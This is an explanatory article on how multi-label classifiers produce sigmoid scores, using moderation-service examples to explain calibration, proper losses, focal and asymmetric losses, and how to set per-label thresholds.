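# Sigmoid scores in multi-label classifiers: what they mean, how well they are calibrated, and how to read them

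## How a multi-label classifier produces its scores

Multi-label classification means deciding which labels from a fixed list apply to an input, whether none, one or several. For example, a moderation system may check a post for violence, hate and harassment at the same time. Other uses include assigning diagnosis codes to a hospital record and identifying the species calling in a forest recording. Most multi-label classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 for each label.

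The August 2026 version of *Moderation*, OpenAI's developer guide to its free moderation service, shows the full output for a single frame of a war film. The model gave the frame 0.860 for violence and 0.377 for graphic violence. The other eleven categories, which include harassment, hate and self-harm, all scored below 0.003. The output also includes a true-or-false flag for each category, and only the violence flag is true.

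The two larger scores add up to 1.237, which is possible because they aren't shares of a single whole. OpenAI defines violence as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, and graphic violence as content that does so in graphic detail. A frame that fits the narrower category therefore also fits the wider one, so a high score for one doesn't imply a low score for the other.

### When labels compete

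In single-label classification, exactly one label is correct. If a photograph shows one dog, evidence that it is a beagle is also evidence that it is not a basset hound or a bloodhound. In multi-label classification, several labels can be correct at once. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described the model behind OpenAI's first moderation service in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. In one batch of texts that they selected for labelling, the shares for eight harm categories and for safe text add up to about 114%, because some texts have more than one label.

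The two tasks call for different last steps. A neural network first computes a logit for each label, an unbounded number that is higher the more strongly the network associates the input with the label. Another function then squeezes the logits into the range from 0 to 1. For multi-label work the usual choice is the sigmoid,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which takes one logit z and disregards the rest. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 3 becomes 0.95 and a logit of −3 becomes 0.05. Single-label classifiers usually have a softmax instead, which divides e^z for each label by the sum of e^z over all K labels:

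softmax(z_i) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)).

The outputs of a softmax always add up to 1.

*Neural networks*, a lesson in Google's machine learning course, compares sigmoid and softmax scores for a picture of a pear. The sigmoid scores are 0.34 for apple, 0.18 for orange, 0.84 for pear and 0.07 for grape, which add up to 1.43. The softmax scores are 0.19, 0.12, 0.63 and 0.06, which add up to 1. Pear scores highest in both cases. The lesson says that softmax can't be used for a bowl that holds both apples and oranges, because softmax assumes that each example belongs to exactly one class.

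### The war film through both functions

The inverse of the sigmoid, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), recovers the logit from a score by taking the logarithm of the odds. For violence, the odds are 0.860 to 0.140, or 6.14, which gives a logit of 1.81. For graphic violence, they are 0.377 to 0.623, or 0.605, which gives −0.50. Applying a softmax to these two logits produces numbers quite different from the sigmoid scores.

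| Category | Score in the guide | Logit, if the score came from a sigmoid | Softmax over the two logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.860 | 1.81 | 0.91 |
| Graphic violence | 0.377 | −0.50 | 0.09 |

The logits in this illustration are reconstructed. OpenAI does not state the model's output function in the guide or in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). In the post that announced the model, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI reported calibrating the scores, so the published figures may reflect some further adjustment to the network's raw output.

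Graphic violence has the same logit in both calculations, yet its score drops from 0.38 to 0.09 because the denominator changes. The sigmoid divides e^(−0.50), which is 0.605, by 0.605 + 1, giving 0.377. The softmax replaces the 1 with 6.14, the exponential of the logit for violence, and 0.605 / (0.605 + 6.14) is 0.09. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes a sigmoid as a softmax over two classes, one of which has its logit fixed at zero. Each sigmoid therefore compares "this label applies" with "it doesn't", while the softmax here compares violence with graphic violence.

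Two changes to the example show the problems this causes. If a more violent frame raises the violence logit from 1.81 to 4 and leaves the other logit alone, the sigmoid score for graphic violence stays at 0.377, but the softmax score falls to 0.01. The softmax therefore gives the more violent frame a lower score for graphic violence. If the frame instead shows an empty meadow and both logits are −5, the sigmoids give each label 0.007. The softmax gives each label 0.5, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change its output, so its scores don't show that neither label fits. Adding a "none of these" label could fix the second problem but not the first.

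Some designers prefer sigmoids even when the labels are mutually exclusive. *SIDE* (2025), an image classifier built so that people can inspect the reasons for its decisions, replaces softmax with sigmoids. On a picture of a snake, its scores spread over five kinds of snake that share visual features. The scores are informative about resemblance, but reading them as probabilities takes more care, because a snake belongs to only one species and the probabilities of mutually exclusive labels cannot add up to more than 1.

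### One network, one output per label

Multi-label classifiers usually use one large shared network to turn the input into an internal representation. A small output unit for each label, called a head, then computes that label's logit from the representation. OpenAI's 2022 moderation model was a GPT-family language model with eight heads, one per category, in place of the final layer. Markov and colleagues compared this design with a single deeper unit that produced all eight logits together, and found that the separate heads interfered with one another less and needed fewer parameters.

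Newer moderation models often follow the same plan. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, built a classifier for conversations between people and AI assistants that returns fourteen scores for a user's request and fourteen for the assistant's reply, all in one pass through the network. They call the scores independent, which means only that the last step treats each label separately. The logits still come from shared parts of the network, and in some designs the labels affect one another before the last step. GLiGuard, a much smaller moderation model, takes the names of the labels as input and processes them along with the text, so the representation of each label carries information about all the others in its task (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026, *GLiGuard*). Presumably the score for one harm category could change if a user removed another from the list,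 even though the final function is a sigmoid. GLiGuard uses a softmax for its safe-or-unsafe verdict, where only one answer can be right.

*Shieldstral* (2026) instead puts each moderation question to a language model in yes-or-no form, and the score is a softmax over the logits for "yes" and "no". Each question has its own pair of answers, so the categories don't compete. A softmax over two logits equals a sigmoid of the difference between them.

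The standard training loss for each label is binary cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the score given to the correct answer. When a model scores a frame 0.860 for violence, the loss is 0.15 if the frame is listed as violent in the dataset and 1.97 if it is listed as not violent. Training adjusts the network that produces the logits to reduce the total loss over all inputs and labels.

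This requires a correct answer for every label that enters the loss, and often nobody has supplied one. A text marked as fraud may never have been checked for other illegal activity. Ovalle and colleagues judged that counting every unmarked category as a "no" would penalise categories that often occur together and give the rare ones too many negatives. They gave each harmful text at most one explicit "no", in a category unrelated to its marked ones, and left the remaining unmarked categories out of the loss. Safe texts counted as "no" in all fourteen categories. They also trained the classifier to reproduce a larger classifier's averaged scores on 106,978 unlabelled texts.

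A system turns a score into a decision by treating the label as present when the score is at or above a threshold. Zaratiana and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for every label, but if no label reaches it, GLiGuard returns the highest-scoring one. Ovalle and colleagues also start at 0.5 but advise teams to choose their own thresholds using a labelled sample of their conversations. The flags on the war film are consistent with a threshold of 0.5, but also with thresholds of 0.7 for violence and 0.4 for graphic violence, and OpenAI gives no threshold figures in the guide. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports that the service flagged an image for violence at 0.35, lower than the graphic-violence score that went unflagged in the war film. One user's report is weak evidence, but it suggests that the service does not use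 0.5 for every label.

### Terms for judging a score

A classifier is calibrated for a label when its scores match how often the label is correct. For example, 80% of the inputs it scores 0.8 for violence should be violent. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, stresses that one can measure calibration only over a whole dataset, so the war-film frame alone cannot show whether 0.860 was a good score for it. With many labels, one must also choose what to count, and *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) treats the decision on each label as the natural unit.

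A label's base rate is the share of inputs in a given stream that truly carry that label, so it can differ between streams. Markov and colleagues found violence in 0.48% of texts drawn at random from OpenAI's traffic, but in 9.92% of a batch picked with the help of an earlier model. When the base rate is low, a positive result can be much weaker evidence than it seems. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a coronavirus test that is right 80% of the time. If 0.1% of the population is infected, someone who tests positive has only about a 0.4% chance of being infected.

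A reference label is the label recorded in a dataset, which developers use to mark a prediction right or wrong. It does not have to come from a person. Ovalle and colleagues used the verdict of a jury of language models as the label for 60,361 of their training records. When they compared the jury with the majority of three human annotators, the two agreed on 88% of requests and 83% of responses.

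Rater disagreement occurs when people give different labels to the same input. Dataset builders have traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label and removed disagreement as noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly question this assumption. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), annotators may disagree because they hold different views of the correct label or because they apply a shared view inconsistently. Averaging their answers recovers a shared view only in the second case.

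A model-label conflict occurs when a model's confident score disagrees with the reference label, and either may be wrong. Markov and colleagues used these conflicts to find labelling mistakes. They split their training data in two, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the other half. They flagged the texts where prediction and label disagreed, then audited a random sample of them. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, they had the whole flagged set relabelled.

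People read a score such as 0.860 in three ways. The first is as the probability that the label applies, so that about 86 in 100 images with this score would meet the definition of violence. OpenAI described its scores in roughly these terms in 2024. The second is as a ranking signal, which means that the frame is a stronger candidate for violence than an image at 0.6, but the number has no further meaning until someone sets a threshold. The third is as a label share, the fraction of a stated group of people who would apply the label. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, which introduces a service for scoring online comments, leans toward this reading because it bases scores on the impact that people perceive a comment to have on a conversation. The same score can be right under one reading and wrong under another. If all of a hundred raters would call the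 frame violent, its label share is 1, so 0.860 is too low. As a probability, 0.860 may still be sound if about 14 in 100 of the other images with that score are not violent.

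## The score as a probability that the label applies

One reason to read 0.860 as a probability is the training loss. Expected binary cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals the label's true probability, so a classifier that minimises it outputs probabilities, whether or not its developers intended it to.

### Why the true probability has the lowest loss

Suppose that inputs of a certain kind carry a label with probability h, and that the classifier gives all of them the score q. The loss is −log q on those that carry the label and −log(1 − q) on those that don't, so the expected loss is

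L(q) = −h log q − (1 − h) log(1 − q).

Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, finds the minimum by differentiating:

L′(q) = −h/q + (1 − h)/(1 − q) = (q − h) / (q(1 − q)).

For any q between 0 and 1 the denominator is positive, so the slope has the same sign as q − h. The loss falls as q rises towards h and increases once q passes h. The second derivative, h/q² + (1 − h)/(1 − q)², is positive everywhere, so q = h is the only minimum. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper.

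If h is 0.8, a score of 0.8 gives an average loss of 0.500. An overcautious score of 0.6 raises the average loss to 0.592, and an overconfident score of 0.99 raises it to 0.929, because one input in five then has a very large loss.

The result also holds for multiple labels. A multi-label classifier adds up the losses for its labels, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) notes that a sum of strictly proper rules is strictly proper. Each label's best score therefore doesn't depend on the scores of the others. However, h is the rate at which the *reference label* is positive, so if annotators regularly overlook one kind of violence, the best score for examples of it will be lower.

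Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the usual ways of scoring weather forecasts tempted forecasters to predict something other than what they expected. He proposed taking the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, adding it up over "rain" and "no rain", and averaging over occasions, so that perfect forecasts score 0 and the worst possible score 2. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions and the forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would have done best to give rain a probability of 0.3 every time, for a score of 0.42. Cross-entropy is a closely related rule, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed with the sign reversed in 1952. Gneiting and Raftery trace the word "proper" for such rules to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

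### What the probability is a probability of

A probability forecast is a claim about many cases, so a single outcome can't show whether the forecaster is any good. The UK Met Office used to explain on its website that a dry day doesn't prove an 80% forecast of rain wrong, but that over a long run of days with that forecast, one should expect rain on about 80% of them. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) quote this explanation in *Classifier Calibration* and reproduce a table of 123 forecasts that the meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. Hallenbeck had put the chance of rain between 40% and 49% on 15 occasions, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%.

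Calibration is a weaker property than the derivation might suggest. In the derivation, h is specific to one kind of input, while calibration concerns all inputs that share a score. Suppose half of the images scored 0.86 come from war films and half from boxing matches, and 98% of the war film images and 74% of the boxing images are violent. The score is calibrated because 86% of these images are violent overall. But a moderator who knows that one of them comes from a war film should put the probability that it is violent at 98%.

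A classifier can be calibrated and still be useless. A model that gave every text in Markov and colleagues' random sample the base rate for violence, 0.0048, would match the observed frequency perfectly but would not separate violent texts from the others. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, give the example of a city where it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 50% every morning is calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

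A rival forecaster who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one is miscalibrated, since it always rains after the 90% forecasts, but the rival's forecasts are more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The rival also has a lower average cross-entropy loss, 0.105 compared with 0.693 for the forecaster who always says 50%. Berta and colleagues explain that this loss is the sum of calibration error and a remainder called refinement, which measures how well the scores separate the cases. The 50% forecaster's loss is all refinement, while the rival's is all calibration error. Training with cross-entropy therefore pushes a classifier to do better than always predicting the base rate when it can, but checking only its calibration doesn't show whether it has.

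### Setting a threshold from costs

Why do people want probabilities, when a system ultimately has to flag an image or leave it alone? Because a probability turns the choice of threshold into arithmetic. Let p be the probability that an image is violent, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the image has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p·c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when p is above

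t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example in which a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, so the threshold is 0.8.

A children's platform with a threshold of 0.05 would flag the war film frame for both violence and graphic violence, while a film archive with a threshold of 0.8 would flag it only for violence. Neither needs a new model, and if the archive later opens a section for schools, it can lower its threshold there. The consequences of errors can also differ between labels, so a platform might reasonably set a threshold of 0.05 for self-harm and 0.8 for harassment.

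A threshold as low as 0.05 means acting on labels that are probably wrong. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, justifies this with the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 4%, but a $50 payment only at about 23%. If the score is a calibrated probability, the bank can calculate the right threshold for each payment from these figures. With uncalibrated scores, someone has to search for a new threshold on labelled examples whenever the costs change.

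*Composite Binary Losses* (2009) proves that minimising a loss leads to the right decision at every threshold if and only if the loss is strictly proper. Other losses may still lead to the right decision at a threshold fixed in advance.

*Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that, given enough data, cutting estimated probabilities at the cost threshold is the best policy when the model family includes the true probabilities. When it doesn't, the best classifier itself depends on the ratio of the costs, so the paper recommends building the costs into training. Elkan instead recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. For a service that sends the same scores to thousands of customers with different costs, only Elkan's approach is workable, even if each customer loses a little accuracy.

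### Where the proof stops short

The derivation assumes that the loss is averaged over every input the classifier could receive, and that q can take the best value for each kind of input. In practice, training uses a limited sample and a particular family of models. Either restriction can produce a classifier with low loss but poorly calibrated scores.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which logistic regression, a sigmoid applied to a weighted sum of the inputs, is badly miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Half of the points have the label and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The other half don't have it and are spread evenly between −3 and 1. The true probability of the label is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. A smooth S-shaped curve can't fit those steps, so even the curve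 with the lowest loss gives scores that don't match how often the label applies. This matters for multi-label classifiers because developers sometimes freeze the shared network and train only the heads, and a head that is a single linear unit is then a logistic regression.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that a classifier is perfectly calibrated if no adjustment of its scores would lower the expected loss. If only 80% of the inputs scored 0.9 carry the label, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 would lower the loss. Because this condition concerns only adjustments to the scores, a classifier can be calibrated even if its scores are far from the true probability for each input. A deep network could adjust its scores this way with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues argue heuristically that a network trained until no easy reductions in loss remain should be close to calibrated.

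However, those gains are on new inputs, while training lowers the loss on inputs the network has already seen. This is the main objection to reading raw scores as probabilities. A training input usually appears with one recorded answer, 1 or 0. When the answer is 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit is q − 1, which is negative at every finite logit, so raising the logit always lowers the loss further. The loss is 0.049 at a logit of 3, 0.0025 at 6 and 0.00005 at 10.

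Whether this does harm depends on how much the network can memorise. Suppose the training set holds 100 similar frames, 80 of them labelled violent. A small model that can't tell them apart minimises its training loss by scoring them all 0.8. A large model can identify each frame by some accidental detail and push 80 scores towards 1 and 20 towards 0, which takes the training loss almost to zero. Similar new frames then get scores near 0.99 or 0.01, depending on which training frames they resemble. If these resemblances are unrelated to violence, only 80% of the new frames scored 0.99 are violent, and the average loss on new frames is about 1.48, compared with 0.50 for the small model.

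*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports overconfidence in trained networks. It measures expected calibration error (ECE) by sorting predictions into 15 groups by confidence, then averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by group size. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, with confidence well above its accuracy. A five-layer network of an older design had an ECE of 4.9%. During part of the training of another 110-layer network, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose, because the network's confidence became less reliable even as it chose the correct class more often.

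Guo and colleagues linked the problem to larger networks and weaker regularisation (fewer limits on how closely a network can fit its training data), but said they couldn't claim causality. Their networks chose one class per input, mostly through a softmax, so their figures don't transfer to sigmoid scores. The mechanism still applies, because training on a hard label pushes a sigmoid's logit towards infinity in the same way.

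*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) isolates the effect outside classification, in networks that reconstruct scenes from images and estimate their own error at each pixel. When the researchers trained the part that estimates the error to the optimum of its loss, it was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on frames it hadn't seen. More training couldn't fix this, because the optimum itself was miscalibrated for new frames. The gap can be wide when there is little data. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), which proposes a different loss for such cases, describes the guarantee of ordinary cross-entropy there as "far from being reached".

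### Newer networks and the case for correction

Deep networks are not always overconfident. Błasiok and colleagues point to later image classifiers and language models that were well calibrated without any correction. They attribute this to massive training sets, with which lowering the loss on the training data amounts to lowering it on new data. A moderation classifier gets only part of that benefit. Its shared network may come from a language model trained on a huge amount of text, but its heads learn from a much smaller set of labelled examples, which the classifier can still memorise.

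Some newer networks are underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three recent image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and found all three underconfident on images similar to their training data. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4%. An older network, a Vision Transformer, was right 81.8% of the time but had an ECE of 3.8%.

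Modern regularisation may be part of the reason. Label smoothing, for example, replaces the training targets 1 and 0 with values such as 0.95 and 0.05. By the derivation above, the best score for an input that certainly carries the label is then 0.95. This built-in underconfidence can offset overconfidence from memorising. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that models trained with label smoothing had the best calibration before any correction, but recommended training without it and correcting the scores afterwards.

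The main reply to the objection is that a developer can recalibrate a finished model by fitting one or two constants on labelled data not used in training. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides every logit by the same number. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and Hekler and colleagues used it to cut ConvNeXt's from 9.4% to 1.6%, so it can correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. For the frames that scored 0.99 when 80% were violent, dividing the logit by 3.3 gives 0.80. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the logit, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as strictly more expressive than temperature scaling for yes-or-no labels. Neither method changes how inputs rank on a single label, as long as the multiplier is positive.

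Fitting one or two constants on held-out examples is a good remedy because so few parameters can't memorise thousands of examples. The loss on those examples, unlike the training loss, is therefore close to the expected loss in the derivation, and minimising it pulls the scores towards the observed frequencies. But the examples have to come from the inputs the classifier will receive in use, and they have to include enough positives. At the rate that Markov and colleagues found, 1,000 randomly drawn texts would contain about five violent ones, which is only enough for a rough estimate of the probability. Most harm categories that a moderation service scores are also rare in ordinary traffic.

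## The score as a ranking signal to be cut at a threshold

A platform that receives 10,000 reported posts a day, with moderators to read 200 of them, needs to find the 200 posts most likely to break its rules. Any score that puts the posts in the right order is enough to identify them, even if it isn't a probability. Halving or squaring every score would send the moderators the same posts. If the platform also removes some posts automatically, it needs a threshold, which its staff can find by trying candidates on labelled examples, whatever scale the scores are on.

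The F-measure combines precision, the share of flagged inputs that carry the label, with recall, the share of inputs carrying the label that the classifier flags. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks inputs in the same order as their true probabilities can reach the best possible F-measure with the right threshold. The square or logit of the true probability therefore works as well for this purpose as the probability itself.

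Reading scores as a ranking also fits how developers train many multi-label classifiers. Training with cross-entropy justifies reading scores as probabilities, but developers often replace cross-entropy with a loss that is not minimized at the true probability. The resulting score would not be a probability even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

### Losses that move the scores

Most labels are absent from most inputs, so under plain cross-entropy the absent labels supply most of the loss. The simplest remedy is to multiply the loss on positives by a weight w. If the true probability is h, the expected loss for a score q becomes −wh log q − (1 − h) log(1 − q), which is lowest at

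q = wh / (wh + 1 − h).

With w = 9, an input whose true probability is 0.1 gets a score of 0.5. The weight multiplies the odds by 9, which adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to every logit for that label, so the order of the scores stays the same.

Oguntade (2026), in *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal*, built classifiers for social media posts that set one group against another. The weight for each label was the number of negatives divided by the number of positives, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to the label's base rate. Of the 3,222 English posts, 1,150 had political targets and 72 had targets defined by gender or sexuality, so 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 36% on the political label and about 2% on the gender label. A post that scores 0.5 for political and 0.9 for gender is more likely to be political, because with the gender label's weight of about 44, 0.9 corresponds to a probability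 of only 17%. The scores rank posts correctly within each label, but they can't be used to rank the labels of a single post. A rule like GLiGuard's, which returns the highest-scoring label when none reaches the threshold, could therefore pick the wrong label.

For an input with score q, focal loss multiplies the loss on a positive by (1 − q)^γ and the loss on a negative by q^γ. This changes the shape of the loss as well as its size, so inputs that the classifier already scores well contribute little to the total loss. With γ = 2, a positive scored 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss.

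Focal loss is lowest at the score where the upward pull from inputs that carry the label balances the downward pull from inputs that don't. With γ = 2 and a score of 0.7, each positive pulls up with a slope of 0.34 and each negative pulls down with a slope of 3.32. These balance when there are 9.7 positives for every negative, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to a true probability of 0.91. Under cross-entropy, the slopes at 0.7 are 1.43 and 3.33, which balance at a true probability of 0.7.

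Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that focal loss preserves the order of the true probabilities but is not strictly proper for any exponent above 0. With many competing classes, it can make a classifier overconfident or underconfident. They also proved that a top score above 0.5 is always too low. In a yes-or-no question, one of the two answers nearly always scores above 0.5, so the best focal score for a single label is closer to 0.5 than the true probability. Like label smoothing, this bias can offset overconfidence from memorising the training data.

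Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues (2020) argued in *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification* that a focal loss exponent high enough to reduce the loss from easy negatives also reduces the loss from rare positives. They gave positives and negatives separate exponents and got their best results with 0 for positives, which is ordinary cross-entropy. With an exponent of 4 for negatives, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.19, because the loss at that score is steeper for a positive than for a negative (slopes of 2 and 0.47 in absolute value). They also subtracted a small margin m from the scores of negatives, so an absent label scored below m adds nothing to the loss.

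The table converts scores into true probabilities for all three choices, leaving out the margin and assuming that training reached the lowest expected loss.

| Score | Positives weighted by 9 | Focal loss, exponent 2 | Asymmetric loss, exponents 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.997 | 0.92 |

Ben-Baruch and colleagues evaluated their asymmetric loss by mean average precision (mAP), which depends only on how the scores order the images for each label. They sorted the images by their score for a label, took the precision at the position of each image that carries the label, and averaged first over those positions and then over the labels. On MS-COCO, a collection of photographs tagged with 80 kinds of object, cross-entropy reached an mAP of 84.0%, focal loss 85.1% and the asymmetric loss 86.6%.

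With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, all of these losses would produce the same ranking, so the gain must come from how the networks learn from limited data. Ben-Baruch and colleagues argue that cross-entropy gives the negatives so much weight that the network learns poor features for the positives. Lowering the threshold afterwards wouldn't repair those features. If this argument is right, a developer who chooses cross-entropy for its probabilities may get a worse ranking.

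### Asymmetry without losing the probability

Cheng and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Multi-label Deep Neural Networks*, argue that developers can have both accurate classification and calibrated probabilities. They prove that the asymmetric loss is not strictly proper for any positive exponents, with or without the margin.

Without the margin, each score corresponds to exactly one true probability, as in the table, so a formula can convert the scores to true probabilities without changing their ranking. With a margin m, the loss for an absent label is zero at any score between 0 and m, and the formula converts all scores in that range to 0, so inputs that the network had ranked against one another become tied. In most of their tests the conversion lowered mAP by less than one point, but for one network on VISPR, a set of photographs tagged for privacy risks, mAP fell from 53.0%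 to 43.9%.

Their alternative, the strictly proper asymmetric (SPA) loss, keeps different loss curves for present and absent labels but replaces the sigmoid with a function matched to the curves. In their settings, a present label with logit z has the ordinary loss log(1 + e^(−z)), while an absent label has

(1/5) log(1 + e^(3(z − 1))).

An absent label with a logit of −2 therefore pulls the logit down with a slope of 0.00007, compared with 0.12 under cross-entropy, so easy negatives have almost no effect on training. Let P and N be the sizes of the slopes for a present and an absent label at a given logit, and let h be the true probability. At the best logit the two pulls balance, so hP = (1 − h)N, which gives h = N / (N + P). Cheng and Vasconcelos use this ratio as the score, so it equals the true probability at the optimum. A logit of 0 becomes 0.05 and a logit of 1 becomes 0.53, where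 a sigmoid would give 0.50 and 0.73. The same correction works for weighted positives, where it means subtracting ln w from the logit before applying the sigmoid.

To improve calibration on limited data, Cheng and Vasconcelos add a second term to the loss, the label-pair regulariser. For an image with a dog and no cat, it uses the probability that the dog is the one present, given that exactly one of the two is. If the scores imply odds of a for the dog and b for the cat, this probability is a / (a + b). With scores of 0.8 for the dog and 0.3 for the cat, the odds are 4 and 0.43, and the probability is 0.90. The regulariser is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs of one present and one absent label. An MS-COCO image with three labels present and 77 absent has 231 such pairs, so each image puts many more constraints on the scores. The formula assumes that labels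 are independent given the image. Cheng and Vasconcelos concede that this assumption is imperfect, and it would clearly fail for violence and graphic violence.

They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on four image datasets. They measured calibration with the average calibration error, which, unlike ECE, counts each group of scores equally, however few predictions it contains. Most scores in a multi-label task are near 0 and would dominate an average weighted by group size. The table gives their results for the convolutional network on MS-COCO, in percent.

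| Training loss | mAP | Average calibration error | Largest gap in any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 72.2 | 8.2 | 17.0 |
| Focal | 74.8 | 20.1 | 34.9 |
| Focal, scores converted | 74.8 | 11.1 | 20.3 |
| Asymmetric | 77.5 | 30.6 | 46.0 |
| Asymmetric, scores converted | 77.0 | 15.0 | 26.0 |
| SPA | 77.8 | 5.3 | 12.0 |
| SPA with label-pair regulariser | 77.7 | 4.2 | 9.3 |

The pattern held for all eight combinations of network and dataset. The average calibration error ranged from 22.8% to 31.7% for the asymmetric loss, from 6.0% to 11.5% for cross-entropy, and from 2.1% to 5.5% for SPA with the regulariser. The mAP of SPA with the regulariser was higher than that of the asymmetric loss or within about a point of it. Most of the improvement comes from the new loss. Adding the regulariser to the asymmetric loss on MS-COCO reduced its error only from 30.6% to 29.4%.

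Cheng and Vasconcelos also tested a task in which ranking depends on calibration. A user searches for images with some labels and without others, such as dogs but not on a beach, and the system ranks images by multiplying the scores for the wanted labels by one minus the scores for the unwanted ones. Suppose a network trained with exponents 0 and 4 gives image A 0.5 for dog and 0.1 for beach, and image B 0.7 for dog and 0.5 for beach. The products are 0.45 for A and 0.35 for B, so A ranks first. But with the true probabilities from the first table, and again treating the labels as independent, A has a 19% chance of matching the search and B has a 51% chance. The product depends on the size of each score, so ranking images correctly on each label separately doesn't guarantee a correct combined ranking.

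The test covered all searches with up to five labels. The network trained with the asymmetric loss did worse than the one trained with cross-entropy, although it ranked images better on single labels. SPA did best on all four datasets, and its lead over the asymmetric loss grew with the number of labels in the search.

These results are less decisive for someone who only sorts or flags inputs one label at a time, because SPA is at most about a point better than the asymmetric loss on that task. Cheng and Vasconcelos also did not try the simpler fix of recalibrating the asymmetric scores on held-out data, except through the conversion formula. Platt scaling might have removed much of the 30.6% error. But their results do remove one argument for treating the score as a ranking signal, the claim that a developer must give up usable probabilities to get a good ranking on unbalanced labels.

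### One threshold per label

There is no special reason to cut these scores at 0.5. Developers usually choose each label's threshold by trying many values on validation data, labelled examples that the network did not train on, and keeping the one with the highest F1, which weights precision and recall equally. Oguntade first searched for the best single threshold between 0.20 and 0.80, then adjusted each label's threshold in steps of 0.01 within 0.15 of that value. For a classifier that identifies the targets of Swahili posts, this raised macro-F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores, from 0.132 to 0.556. For English posts, the best result rose from 0.245 to 0.464.

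These figures come from the same examples that Oguntade used to choose the thresholds, so they overstate the method's performance. On the official test sets, the scores were 0.498 for Swahili and 0.341 for English. Oguntade attributes the drop to differences between the training and test data, but some of it probably comes from thresholds overfitted to the validation set.

When the scores are calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best F1 the classifier can achieve, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the sum of the number of actual positives and the number of flagged inputs. Flagging one more input with score s adds 2s to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if s is above half of its current value. A label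 with a best F1 of 0.8 should therefore have a threshold of 0.4, and no label should have a threshold above 0.5, because F1 is at most 1.

For a label with a weight of 44 and a best F1 of 0.4, the threshold should be 0.2 on the true probability, which is 0.92 on the weighted scores. Oguntade's search stopped at 0.9, so it may have missed the best threshold for the rarest label.

The cost rule sets the threshold by how bad each kind of error is, whereas the F1 rule sets it by how well the classifier does on the whole batch. Under the F1 rule, an input with a probability of 0.1 may therefore be flagged in one batch and not in another. The F1 rule also sets the lowest thresholds for the labels that the classifier handles worst. A best F1 of 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.05, which is what the cost rule would give if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, even though nobody has judged misses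 to be that much worse.

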